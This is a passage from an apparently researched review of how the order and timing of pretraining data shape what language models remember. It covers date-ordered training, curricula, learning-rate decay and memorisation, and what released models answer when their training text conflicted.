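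Each question names a year and follows five worked examples about the same year. The model then chooses among four answers, most of which were right for the same subject in neighbouring years. Random guessing scores about 25%, and a model that knows every coach a club has had may do no better if it can't match them to years. In a separate test, the model writes its own answer and gets an F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match).

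Each date-ordered model scored highest on the year just before its cutoff. The one with a 2025 cutoff got 34.1% for 2018, 32.4% for 2020, 38.2% for 2023 and 38.6% for 2024. The shuffled model scored best on 2015 and 2020 and almost at chance on 2024, although its training pages ran through that year. Its scores across years followed much the same pattern at every stage of training, so more shuffled text did not make its knowledge more current.

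The date-ordered run shows a modest recency effect. The final model scores about 14 points above chance on its best year and 6 points higher on that year than on its worst. The loss of older facts is also far milder than in Zhao and Zhu's date-ordered models. One likely reason is that Fabre and colleagues sorted pages by when a crawler collected them, not by when someone wrote them. A crawl from 2025 still contains match reports from 2018 and lists of former coaches, many of them with dates, so old claims keep appearing until the end of training.

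Fabre and colleagues suggest that the shuffled model did best on older years because of the same persistence, which repeats older articles across more crawls. Before deduplication, an article from 2020 could appear in five years' crawls in the shuffled run, and one from 2024 in only one. In the date-ordered run, they could appear in six and two years' crawls, yet the final model did better on 2024. If repetition does favour older facts here, the effect of order outweighed it.

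The shuffled model's score for 2024 may be near chance because it rated the answers about equally likely, or because it was right about some subjects and out of date about others. If it had always chosen an outdated answer, it would have scored well below 25%.

The date-ordered and shuffled models had about equal general ability. Kyutai's *Sequential Helium 6B*, the page that accompanies the released models, reports that both averaged 77.0 on ten standard benchmarks and differed by at most 2.3 points on any one. The date-ordered model trailed for more than half of training before it caught up.

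Released models resembled the shuffled one. Fabre and colleagues tested Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, Olmo 3 and three sizes of Qwen3, and all did worse on more recent questions. Larger Qwen3 models scored higher in every year, but their scores declined in the same way. Only the date-ordered model did better on 2023–2024 than on 2020–2021, and it beat considerably larger models on questions from 2023 onwards. Some of this contrast arises simply because Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023. But other evidence also points to models lagging behind their training cutoffs. For example, *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) estimates a date for the older OLMo-7B that is three years before its cutoff.

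### Whether order explains the Kyutai result

The two Kyutai runs differed in the years they covered as well as in order. The date-ordered run covered 2018 to 2025 and the shuffled run 2020 to 2024, because the researchers had trained the shuffled model before this project began. This weakens the most striking comparison, on questions about 2024, because the final date-ordered model had also trained on a full year of crawls from 2025, and pages collected that year contain plenty of information about 2024.

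The date-ordered model that stopped in 2024 allows a fairer comparison, because Kyutai lists a shuffled model with the same final year and the same amount of training, 2.2 trillion tokens. Every date-ordered model peaked in the year before its cutoff, so this one did best on facts from 2023, while the shuffled models' performance was already declining by that year. The only other difference in the data is that the date-ordered run also included pages from 2018 and 2019, which cannot have contained information about who coached a club in 2023.

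The date-ordered model wasn't trained on a larger amount of recent text either. If the shuffled run drew equally on its five years, it had been trained on about 440 billion tokens from each by this point, compared with 315 billion in the date-ordered run. The date-ordered model's advantage on recent years is therefore hard to explain by anything except order.

The years a training set covers can matter even when order plays no part. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compared pretraining on recent years only with pretraining on all years so far. The models trained on recent years usually predicted the next year's text better on web pages and medical papers, but they had no clear advantage on scientific preprints. Predicting text is a different task from naming a coach, but if the result applies here, the shuffled run's later starting year should have helped it with recent facts.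 Its poor scores on those facts would then be stronger evidence that order matters.

Fabre and colleagues also argue that the older pages were of lower quality, so including them gave the date-ordered run no unfair advantage. As evidence, they took the model that had trained up to 2021 and repeated its cooldown with pages from 2024 instead of 2021. Its average score on the general benchmarks rose from 71.7% to 73.2%.

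Changing only the last 30,000 steps produced a measurable gain, so the crawl years are not interchangeable as training material. This supports their view that the date-ordered model trailed early on partly because its early pages were worse. But the benchmarks test reading, science and common sense, so the result doesn't show whether the 2021 model began to name the coaches of 2024, or whether it could no longer name those of 2021. It also compares only two years, so it can't by itself show anything about 2018 and 2019.

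A cleaner test would train an otherwise identical model on the same crawls from 2018 to 2025 in shuffled order. Without that test, the study gives good evidence that date order improves a model's answers about recent years, but weaker evidence about how much it worsens answers about earlier years. The study also had only one full run of each kind, so the variation between runs is unknown.

### Attempts to recover the older facts

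Fabre and colleagues first tried to restore what the 2025 model had lost by averaging the weights of models from different years. An equal average scored 29.7% on 2018 questions and 24.6% on 2024 questions, worse than the 2025 model on both. Counting the 2025 model most heavily in the average narrowed the gap, but the result still did not beat the 2025 model on questions from any year.

They then repeated the cooldown with a mixture of half new pages from 2025 and half educational pages from 2020. This slightly raised scores on four-option multiple-choice questions about older years, made no difference when the model had to write its own answer, and lowered the scores for 2021 to 2025. Changing the proportions only changed which period's scores fell.

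Zhao and Zhu's mixed training set avoided this trade-off, probably because its older records all named their year, so the model could learn the answer for 2010 separately from the current one. An ordinary web page from 2020 often names the coach without giving the year, and training on it again strengthens an old answer to the same question. Nobody has tested this explanation by adding dates to the Kyutai pages.

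### Little-known subjects

Appearing late in training doesn't help a claim much if the training text rarely mentions its subject. Fabre and colleagues divided the 2024 questions by how often people view each subject's Wikipedia page, a rough measure of how often the subject appears in the training text. When the final date-ordered model had to write its own answers, its F1 score was about 0.4 for the most popular tenth of subjects, 0.17 for those between the top 30% and 40%, and between 0.10 and 0.15 for the bottom half. Even the subjects in the bottom half are fairly well known, because the researchers had already removed most of the obscure ones.

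This resembles the effect of frequency in the earlier experiments, where models failed to learn claims that were too rare. Page views don't measure how often the training text names the 2024 coach compared with earlier coaches of the same club, so the result is better evidence about whether a model learns a recent claim at all than about which of two conflicting claims it favours. A model that trains on the newest pages last has a reasonable chance of naming the current coach of a famous club, but it will usually get the name wrong for a minor one.

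## What curriculum studies show about early and late data

A curriculum orders training documents by some property, usually difficulty or quality. Curriculum experiments offer only indirect evidence about belief, because researchers reorder whole documents and then score the model on general benchmarks, such as school science questions and common-sense puzzles, without checking which of two conflicting claims it favours. But the experiments do measure how much the text at each point in training contributes to the finished model, and that contribution limits how much a claim can gain from its position.

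A curriculum could also put conflicting claims in a particular order by accident. If short match reports name coach A and long profiles name coach B, sorting from shortest to longest puts A before B. None of the studies below checked for such side effects.

### Easy text first

In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 models to test whether easy text should come first. They measured difficulty in six ways: compressibility, variety of vocabulary, readability by a standard formula, length in tokens, tokens per word, and how poorly another language model predicts the text. Most of their models had 500 million parameters and were trained on 10 billion tokens.

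The simplest schedule sorted all the text from easy to hard. Other schedules divided it into ten groups by difficulty and moved through the groups at different speeds. With linear pacing, each group supplied a tenth of the tokens. With quadratic pacing, the hardest group supplied about a quarter and the easiest under 1%, which changed the selection of text the model saw as well as its order. Only strict sorting, linear pacing and an interleaved version that ran from easy to hard ten times come close to changing order alone.

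The sorted runs were mostly ahead early on, but the gap narrowed. Sorting by vocabulary gave a best score 1.8% higher than shuffled training, with 18% fewer steps. Sorting by length matched the shuffled score with 27% fewer steps. The researchers ran six of the paced and interleaved settings three times each, and the gains held on average.

Some models peaked before they reached the hardest text, so the benefit might have come from leaving that text out. To check, the researchers trained new models on only the text from before the peak, in shuffled order. These models did better than models trained on all the text shuffled, but worse than models that saw the same pre-peak text in its original order. Selection therefore explains part of the gain, and order explains the rest. The comparison slightly favours order, because the researchers chose each cut-off where the ordered model scored highest.

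The clearest result for early order comes from a longer run by Zhang and colleagues, who trained one model on 10 billion tokens sorted by vocabulary and another on the same tokens shuffled. Both models then trained on the same 10 billion new tokens in random order. The first model still ended 2.6% ahead, so early order can have a lasting effect on general ability. However, they kept the learning rate constant throughout, and the opposite kind of curriculum, which saves the best text for last, depends heavily on that choice.

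### The best text last

In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (2025), Luo, Sun and colleagues sorted 30 billion tokens of web text by a quality score and trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on them. At a constant learning rate, models that saw the best text last reached a much lower loss on held-out high-quality text than models trained on shuffled text. When the best text came first, the loss rose as training went on. Each model did best on the kind of text it had seen most recently, which resembles a recency effect.

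The advantage of putting the best documents last mostly disappeared when the learning rate fell in the usual way, from 0.003 to 0.00001. The model then saw those documents when each training step was up to 300 times smaller than at the peak. Longer decays and decays to lower rates shrank the advantage further.

Lowering the learning rate averages out the noise of individual batches. Luo and colleagues tried to get the same benefit at a constant rate by averaging the weights of the last six checkpoints. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

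| Learning rate | Shuffled text | Best text last |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual decay over the whole run | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| Level, then decay near the end | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| Constant, with checkpoints averaged | 49.94 | 50.95 |

Decaying the learning rate less also helped. Sorted text did best with a final rate of about a third of the peak, while shuffled text did best with one near zero. Combining milder decay with averaging gained 1.64 points over shuffled text with ordinary decay.

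Two 2026 studies found that the effect of adding curated text late in training depends on how the learning rate decays. One of them, *Index SLM Technical Report*, compares four training runs of a small language model. The run that combined a late, steep learning rate decay with extra curated text in the last tenth of training scored highest, at 38.10. With a gradual decay, the model did slightly worse with the same curated text than without it.

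The larger study, *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026), covers more than 250 runs. In the main series, a model with 630 million parameters first trained on 200 billion tokens of web text. In a second stage, it trained on another 21 billion tokens, of which a fixed share α was mathematics. The researchers varied γ, the share of mathematics in each batch once it had been introduced. Because the total amount of mathematics was fixed, γ also determined when it was introduced, which was after a fraction 1 − α/γ of the second stage. If α is 10%, for example, the model can train on pure mathematics for the last tenth of that stage, or on an equal mix of mathematics and web text for the last fifth.

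When the learning rate fell throughout the continued run, the earlier, diluted mathematics gave the lower final loss on mathematics. At a constant rate, pure mathematics at the end was best. The texts and their amounts were identical, so the change in learning rate alone reversed the ranking. The best results came from keeping the rate high when the mathematics was introduced and lowering it only near the end. Across 19 series of runs, the best decay lasted for 10% to 40% of the period that contained mathematics. Larger models with a different architecture showed the same pattern, as did a test with computer code in place of mathematics.

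These experiments measure how well models learn a subject, but others show how position affects ordinary batches. *Straight to Zero* tested finished models on their own training batches, in the order of training. Models whose learning rate had stayed constant or fallen only to a tenth of its peak fitted the last batches much better than the rest. Models whose rate had fallen to zero did not, and their loss was lowest on batches slightly before the end. Bergsma and colleagues retrained a model ten times, placing the same high-quality text in a different tenth of the run each time. The text worked best in the tenth from which the model otherwise retained most. That tenth can come well before the end if the learning rate drops in steps.

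The date-ordered runs in the previous section ended at a tenth of the peak learning rate, so a developer who lowers the rate to zero should expect a weaker recency effect.

### How much of this is chance?

Many of the benchmark gains are small enough for luck to matter. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three runs that differed only in their random starting weights and data order. That half-point range is larger than several differences in Luo and colleagues' table. *Physics of Language Models* reports much greater variation on some benchmarks among 1.3-billion-parameter models, even when only the starting weights differed. The reversal between learning-rate schedules is more convincing than any single gain because it recurred across model sizes, datasets and research groups.

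In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation of final loss within each group of five small models was 0.0072 when only the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed and 0.0082 when both did. If the variances from the two sources simply added, the last figure would be about 0.0105. Either source alone is apparently enough to produce most of the spread, though five runs give only a rough estimate. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares Pythia models that differ only in data order or only in starting weights. The kinds of text that contributed most at each stage of training were broadly the same in all normal runs, with perhaps slightly more variation from order than from starting weights.

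None of these comparisons measured whether individual answers, such as the name of a club's coach, changed between shuffles while the average stayed the same.

### The influence of a document at each stage

Curricula move large blocks of text, but the weight of a single document can also be estimated. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, asked how much the final loss would change if one document had been missing from the step where the model met it. Rerunning the training for every document would cost far too much, so they used an approximation:

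influence ≈ η_s × g_test · [(I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1}) … (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1})] g_s

Here g_s and η_s are the document's gradient and the learning rate at step s, and g_test is the gradient of the test text on the finished model. Each H is the Hessian of a later batch, and I is the identity matrix. Every later step therefore shrinks the document's contribution in the directions where that batch's loss is sharply curved. If each step left 99.99% of the contribution, 37% would remain after 10,000 steps and less than 1% after 50,000.

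Wang and colleagues checked the method on a network for recognising handwritten digits, which was small enough to retrain without one example, and the estimates ranked the examples well. They then applied it to a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1% of its usual text. Influence was very high at the start, for less than 4% of the run, then stayed low for a long stretch before rising gradually until the end.

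The opening peak reflects large gradients, which set up the network's basic abilities. Influence rises again later because fewer similar documents follow a late document. A document loses most of its influence when similar ones follow it, since the model would have learned the same thing from them anyway. Low influence therefore doesn't show that the model has forgotten a claim. If a hundred later reports repeat an early report's claim that A is the coach, the early report can have almost no influence on a model that firmly believes the claim.

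In this approximation, a later report naming coach B reduces the influence of an early report naming coach A in the same way that another report naming A would. This is because the researchers estimate each Hessian from products of a gradient with itself, so reversing a later gradient's direction doesn't change the estimate. The report naming B also directly affects the answer, but that effect is counted separately.

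These scores exaggerate the influence of text seen at the start and end of training, because the researchers divided them by the learning rate. In a run with ordinary warm-up and decay, the first and last steps are small, so text there has less effect than the curve suggests. The method also treats the optimiser as plain gradient descent instead of Adam.

A practical test gives the three phases some independent support. The researchers trained models on batches chosen for their similarity to a validation set. Choosing batches this way only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as doing so throughout, and doing so only in the opening phase gave about half the gain. This doesn't mean that early claims have an advantage. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, models seemed to retain no individual facts from before the end of the plateau, so early text may shape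 a model's general abilities even if the model doesn't retain the facts in it.

### Does position predict memorisation?

Older research looked at whole passages instead of averages. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released models of up to 12 billion parameters together with the exact order of their training text. They expected the models to memorise later text better. To test this, they gave a model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model produced the next 32 exactly.

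Memorised sequences were spread evenly over the training run. The number in each batch closely followed a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur at random at a constant rate. Biderman and colleagues concluded that training order had little effect on memorisation.

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, found an effect of order in the same family of models. They measured the log probability of passages before and after training on them, and subtracted the change for passages the model had never seen:

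memorisation = (change for trained passages) − (change for untrained passages)

Suppose the log probability of a group of passages rises by 20 after the model trains on them, while that of unseen passages rises by 15. Training on the first group then accounts for 5 of the 20. The researchers tracked this difference across checkpoints during one pass over the data, using about 14,000 passages.

The immediate gain was larger earlier in the run and roughly followed the learning rate. Most of it then faded, and by the end many groups of passages had no statistically detectable gain left. The model remembered the final batches best. Lesci and colleagues suggest that a model learns more from each new batch when the steps are large, but that large steps also overwrite more of what it learned before. At the end of the run, the steps are small and the model learns less from each batch, but little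 training remains to overwrite it.

Averaged over all positions, the gain levelled off about 25,000 steps after exposure instead of falling to zero, and some trace remained in the larger models. This suggests that Chang and colleagues' straight forgetting line, which reached zero after about 21,000 steps in one test, may level off before reaching zero.

Lesci and colleagues attribute the disagreement with the earlier result to different measures and statistics. The two results are compatible. A single exposure may raise a passage's probability a little without bringing it near exact reproduction, so a recency effect can exist among passages that all fail the 32-token test. The Poisson comparison is also poor at detecting trends. If the number of memorised sequences rose steadily from 4 per batch at the start to 6 at the end, the variance of the counts would be 5.33 instead of the 5 expected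 at a constant rate, a difference that is hard to see on a plot. Finally, a passage that occurs many times counts as memorised wherever a copy appears, which spreads memorised sequences evenly over the run even if the last few copies caused most of the memorisation.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, compared memorised passages that occurred more than five times in Pythia's training text with memorised passages that occurred at most five times. At each checkpoint they simulated a training step and compared its direction with the direction that would improve the model's prediction of each passage. Throughout most of the run, training on other text tended to worsen the model's predictions of the frequently repeated passages, so the model apparently needed further copies to keep them. For the rarer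 passages this effect was close to zero on average, which may be why the model kept them after so few exposures.

The researchers also argue that much memorisation happens very early, because after 1,000 of the 143,000 steps the loss was already lower on the rarer passages than on comparison passages. Exposure can hardly explain this, since a passage with five copies at random positions has only about a 3.5% chance of appearing by then. Unless there were many near-copies, the model found these passages easier to predict before it had seen them. Eichin and colleagues also failed to reproduce the exact-match result for 10% to 20% of the passages that earlier work had listed as memorised, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computers. This makes an all-or-nothing test a poor way to detect small effects of order.

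The position of any one mention should matter little when a claim appears many times, because later mentions restore what the model forgets while training on other text. Position should matter most for rare claims, and mainly when their last mention falls in the final part of the run.

### Changing the pronouns at the end

Biderman and colleagues ran another experiment that comes closer to testing conflicting claims. Starting from saved checkpoints, they repeated the last 7% of training with the same text in the same order, but replaced most masculine pronouns with feminine ones. They then tested whether the models linked occupations with the stereotypical pronoun.

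The stereotyped answers became less common at all four model sizes. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, switched from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite, although the first 93% of its training text was unchanged. Late text can therefore outweigh a much larger amount of earlier text on some questions, even when the learning rate is near the end of its decay.

It is unclear how much of this was due to position, because no comparison run put the altered text at the beginning or scattered it throughout. The change also made feminine pronouns more common in every context, so a model could have learned to prefer "she" in general without revising what it had learned about nurses or mechanics. Learning that general preference is much easier than replacing the name of one club's coach.

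### Statements first and questions later

The order in which a model sees different formats of training data can determine whether it can use a claim at all. Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, fine-tuned three models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters on biographies of 10,000 invented people. They also trained the models on questions and answers about half of these people and tested them on questions about the other half. Two-stage training used the biographies first and then the questions, while mixed training shuffled the two together.

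Both methods taught the models the biographies and the practice questions. But on questions about the other 5,000 people, accuracy was over 38 percentage points higher with mixed training. The researchers also cite an earlier experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which accuracy was 88.6% with mixed training and 9.7% with two-stage training.

To explain the gap, the researchers compared a model's internal activity just before it gives a fact in a biography with its activity just before it answers a question about the same fact. The model usually answered correctly only if the two were similar enough. For one of the six kinds of fact, 76% of cases passed that threshold after mixed training and 20% after two-stage training. When the formats are mixed, the gradients from biographies and questions point in similar directions, and training on either format changes many of the same weights. In two-stage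 training, the model's way of storing the biographies is already established before it sees a question, and training on the questions then changes largely different weights.

A model can therefore store a claim in its weights and still fail to give it when asked. If news reports name coach B while question-and-answer pages still name coach A, a model might complete a news report with B but answer a direct question with A. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment used fine-tuning and its biographies did not contradict each other. Ordinary pretraining also mixes some questions with statements from the start, which should narrow the gap. But many developers add most of their question-and-answer text in the final stage, so a test that uses only questions may underestimate what a model learned earlier from plain text.

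## What released models answer when their training text disagreed

Most models that people use were trained on shuffled text, and few developers publish the order of that text. Researchers can still ask a finished model a question to which its training text probably contained conflicting answers and see which one it gives. These tests can reveal a frequency effect or an outdated answer, but they cannot identify a recency or primacy effect unless the training order is known.

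Suppose a released model names coach A, who left years ago, instead of the current coach, B. Reports about A may have outnumbered reports about B. An old article about A may have landed in one of the last batches by chance, or the developer may have saved an old copy of Wikipedia for the final stage of training. Any of these would lead to the same answer. Many developers also fine-tune a model on instructions before release, which can change the answer again.

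### Dating a model's knowledge

Developers usually publish a model's cutoff date, the date of the newest text in its training set. The model's effective knowledge date, the date whose text or facts it matches best, can be years earlier. In 2024, two research groups published ways to estimate the effective date.

Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured each model's perplexity on the opening of every version. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a lower value means the model predicts a text better. They averaged the results for each month, leaving out the most extreme 5%, and took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective date for Wikipedia.

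Models trained on the Pile, an open dataset from 2020, best fitted versions of Wikipedia articles from March 2020. The Pile's developers had downloaded Wikipedia that month and given it triple weight. RedPajama's model best fitted versions from mid-2019, although its Wikipedia download was from March 2023, because its web crawls contained older versions. Falcon-RW's developers had excluded every page on wikipedia.org, but the model still best fitted versions from around January 2020 because other websites had copied the articles.

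Comparing two versions of Pythia comes close to isolating the effect of frequency. One was trained on the Pile as published and the other on a deduplicated Pile, in which the Wikipedia download no longer had triple weight. Without the extra copies, the sharp minimum at March 2020 disappeared and the effective date moved earlier, towards the Wikipedia versions in the web crawls. Deduplication also changed the rest of the training set, but a frequency effect would produce this shift. Smaller models had noisier curves but the same minimum.

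Perplexity measures how well a model predicts an article's wording, which may not show how it would answer a question, because two versions of a club's page may differ only in the coach's name and a few results. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested answers directly, using questions from *Set the Clock* that gave no date. The largest version of Llama 2, with a cutoff of September 2022, scored highest when they marked it against the answers for 2019. This is consistent with Fabre and colleagues' KairosQA tests, in which open models did worse on more recent facts.

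Llama 2 scored 17.2 out of 100 when its answers were compared with the correct answers for 2022, and 55.9 when they were compared with the best-matching answer from any year. It often gave an answer that had once been right, but many of the newer answers were also in its weights. When Zhao and colleagues added "as of year 2022" and a few examples to the question, the score for 2022 rose to 27.4. Fine-tuning on 5,000 other questions with their 2022 answers raised it to 27.9, even though neither the training nor the test questions mentioned a year.

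The fine-tuning seems to have changed which stored answer the model gave by default, without adding many new facts. The score against the best-fitting year barely changed, from 55.9 to 55.4. The researchers also avoided putting questions from the same Wikipedia page in both sets, and fine-tuning on answers from random years did not bring the model up to date. An outdated answer is therefore weak evidence that a model never learned the newer one or has forgotten it. Zhao and Zhu's shuffled models similarly did well on dated queries but gave no consistent answer to undated ones.

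Fine-tuning worked best when the target year was 2019, and it worked less well for 2022 than for 2010 or 2015. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because the training text contained too little about the latest facts. No prompt or fine-tuning of this kind can retrieve an answer that was missing from the training text, as some official corrections are.

### The current year, by verb tense and by direct question

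Training text also conflicts about what year it is. An article from 2020 might contain the words "In 2022 there will be", and one from 2024 the words "In 2022 there was". *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* uses this difference to test 13 base models, which had no instruction tuning. The researchers gave each model the words "In [year] there" and recorded the first year for which a present or future verb was more probable than a past one. The table compares some of the results with those of the perplexity method.

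| Model | Training data ends | Best-fitting Wikipedia version | Current year by verb tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2019 |
| OLMo 7B | Early 2023 | Early 2020 | 2022 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 |

Across the 13 models, the verb test's estimates of when the training data ended were off by an average of 0.85 years, compared with 2.71 years for the older perplexity method. The comparison is a little unfair because Cheng and colleagues used perplexity to find which version of Wikipedia a model fits, and that version can be years older than the cutoff even when the estimate is right.

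The same model can thus use verb tenses that fit its cutoff, while its match to Wikipedia text points to a date five years earlier. This may be because a model can learn about tense from any sentence with a year and a verb, but can learn who coaches a particular club only from text about that club. The researchers also tried two ways of inferring the current year from factual questions, and neither gave a clear result.

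The order of training is partly known for OLMo 2. Its developers used general web text in the first stage and a smaller, curated selection in the second. The year in the verb test stayed fairly stable within each stage, but between the stages it moved from 2021 to 2023 for the 1-billion-parameter model and from 2022 to 2024 for the 7-billion-parameter one. The researchers also counted how often "In [year] there" came before each tense in samples of the training text. The counts implied a current year of 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second.

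The models' answers shifted towards the text they saw last, although there was less of it. This looks like a recency effect, but the second-stage text also came from different sources and was of higher quality. Separating the effect of order from the effect of content would require training the same model with both stages shuffled together.

Asking a base model for the year directly works much less well. Across ten prompts, the smaller OLMo 2 model's answers averaged 2015 after the first stage. After the second, they averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After instruction tuning on data in which 2023 was the most common year, the model consistently answered 2023. When the researchers shifted all the years in that data by a fixed amount, the stated year shifted by the same amount. The year implied by the model's verb tense followed only some of these shifts, reaching 2040 when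 the target was 2041 but staying at 2020 when the target was 1988.

The two measures also gave different results when the researchers put a target year in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's text. A model fine-tuned with such prompts named the right year for 94.6% of 351 targets, but its verb tense matched the target for only 1.7%. The date a chatbot gives is therefore a poor guide to how current its other answers are.

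### Answers that appear late in training

Checkpoints can show that a model learned an answer late, but results in *What Improves During Pretraining?* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cast doubt on concluding from this that the answer came from text that arrived late.

The researchers used eight models with 4 billion parameters that differed only in the year of the web crawls they were trained on, from 2017 to 2024. For each of 16,239 benchmark questions, they measured every model's loss per token on the question and its correct answer. They scored each question by dividing the standard deviation of the eight losses by their mean. A mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, give a score of 0.05. A high score suggests that the web covered a subject more in some years than in others. It doesn't show when a fact dates from, because each crawl also collected older pages.

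The researchers then followed six other models through pretraining. Early on, these models did about equally well on high-scoring and low-scoring questions. By the end, they did better on the high-scoring questions in 34 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark. The average gap was 7.3 points, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Much of this gap seems to reflect question difficulty, because it shrank to 1.4 points after the researchers adjusted for several measures of difficulty. The faster improvement late in training was not statistically clear when they averaged the results by model family.

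At least in Pythia, late-arriving text does not explain the models' late improvement, because the training text was shuffled. A model might therefore begin to name coach B near the end of training even if reports about B were spread evenly throughout. This is an extrapolation, since the benchmark questions, such as how to tell when baked goods are done, had fixed answers.

### Training on deliberate contradictions

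Researchers use the term "knowledge conflict" both for contradictions within training text and for prompts that contradict what a model has learned. Most benchmarks test the second kind, so they can show how well a model keeps a belief when a prompt contradicts it, but not why the model acquired that belief.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ConflictBank*, mainly studied prompts, but they also ran one experiment on training. They made false versions of facts from Wikidata, for example by replacing an award that the actress Anne Hathaway had won with the Hugo Award for science fiction. A language model then wrote passages supporting each version. The researchers continued pretraining three models on mixtures of original and conflicting passages, in ratios of 1:0, 2:1, 1:1 and 2:3. Each run used 1.06 billion tokens.

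When a third of the text was conflicting, the share of original answers fell by 41.5% in a Llama model and by 37.6% in Mistral-7B. (The paper calls the Llama model Llama 2 in one place and Llama 3 in another.) More conflicting text lowered the share further. But when the researchers put a passage supporting the original answer in the prompt, the models gave that answer regardless of how much of the text conflicted, so a test that supplies such a passage would not detect the change in belief.

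The fall at 2:1 is larger than frequency matching predicts, because the original answer still had twice as much support and the test counted only the most probable choice. The researchers had also chosen questions the models could already answer. Part of the explanation may be that the ratio applied to the whole mixture, so individual facts could have had a different balance. Every run was also the same length, so more conflicting text left less room for the original passages.

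A recency effect may have contributed too, since all the false passages came after the models' original pretraining. But new passages supporting the original answers came at the same time, and the researchers did not vary the order. Two of the three kinds of conflict were not strict contradictions. One gave the false claim a future date, such as 2033, and another attributed it to a different person with the same name. A model that used these details could have learned both versions.

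### Facts that change and facts that people dispute

Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, looked for disagreements already in the training text. They could not search that text, so they used editing histories instead. They counted facts with several recorded edits on Wikidata as changing, and facts with none as stable. To find disputed facts, they looked through controversial Wikipedia articles for edits that another editor had reversed. The final set had 2,500 stable facts, 2,495 changing ones and 694 disputed ones.

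They expected models to be less certain about a fact when the training text contained conflicting claims about it. To test this, they sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and measured how widely the answers were spread. They found no consistent difference between stable and changing facts. Without a passage in the prompt, Llama 2 gave slightly more varied answers about stable facts, while two other models did the reverse.

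The result was clearer when the prompt contained a passage with a substituted answer. Llama 2 gave the passage's answer in 78% of cases for stable facts but only 61% for changing ones. The number of edits predicted resistance to the passage better than popularity did, but all the measures together explained only about 14% of the variation.

However, the finding may not be about changing facts. An earlier benchmark, MuLan, had led to the opposite conclusion, that changing facts are easier to override. *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) repeated both studies and applied each one's method to the other's questions. The table shows how often two models adopted the answer in the prompt when the researchers used the DynamicQA method on both sets of questions.

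| Model | DynamicQA, stable facts | DynamicQA, changing facts | MuLan, stable facts | MuLan, changing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 72.5% | 57.7% | 70.4% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2 | 59.1% | 44.0% | 64.2% | 68.6% |

The choice of questions reversed the result. Dey and colleagues point out that 1,369 of DynamicQA's 2,495 changing facts had only two recorded edits, which might have been corrections or synonyms. Some of these facts, such as who directed a film, don't normally change. MuLan instead covers kinds of fact that change over time. The prompts also differed, since DynamicQA's passages came from Wikipedia and Dey and colleagues had a language model write MuLan's.

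Dey and colleagues also tested Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters. On DynamicQA, changing facts were harder to override at all three sizes. With MuLan's own method and questions, changing facts were clearly easier to override only in the 4-billion-parameter model, by 47.4% to 37.7%. The difference was less than one percentage point at the other two sizes, so there is no good evidence of a trend with size. They conclude that it is still an open question whether a prompt can reliably settle such conflicts.

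Training text also disagrees on questions of opinion. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) tested nine models on up to 107 controversial issues. With no arguments in the prompt, a model took the same side at least 95% of the time in 38.6% of model-issue pairs. For example, Claude Opus 4 was evenly split on whether Ronald Reagan was an effective president, while the other models consistently answered that he was.

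A model that matched the frequencies of claims in its training text would give one-sided answers only where the text was one-sided. But instruction tuning can push a model towards one side or teach it to avoid the question, so the tests do not show how the training text was divided. Many of these positions were not deep beliefs, since adding arguments to the prompt often changed the models' answers.

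### When a memorised answer beats the prompt

In *Memory vs. Context?*, the largest recent study of this question, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. They used 47,299 prompts about capitals and about 1,900 on five other kinds of fact, such as which sport an athlete plays.

Larger models gave the memorised answer more often (rank correlation 0.53). One reason is that small models had often not learned the fact. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book in the test, even when the prompt contained no false claim. Pythia models with about 1.4 billion parameters or more could name most capitals, so the results for capitals are a fairer test of whether a model follows its memory or the prompt.

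In 17 of the 31 models, the memorised capital won more often for countries that people write about more. This fits a frequency effect, but Fouilhé and colleagues estimated how common each country was from general word frequencies, not from the models' own training text. The pattern disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. These models were trained on 36 trillion tokens, which may have been enough for them to learn even rarely mentioned countries well. Alternatively, the word frequencies may be a poor guide to Qwen's training data.

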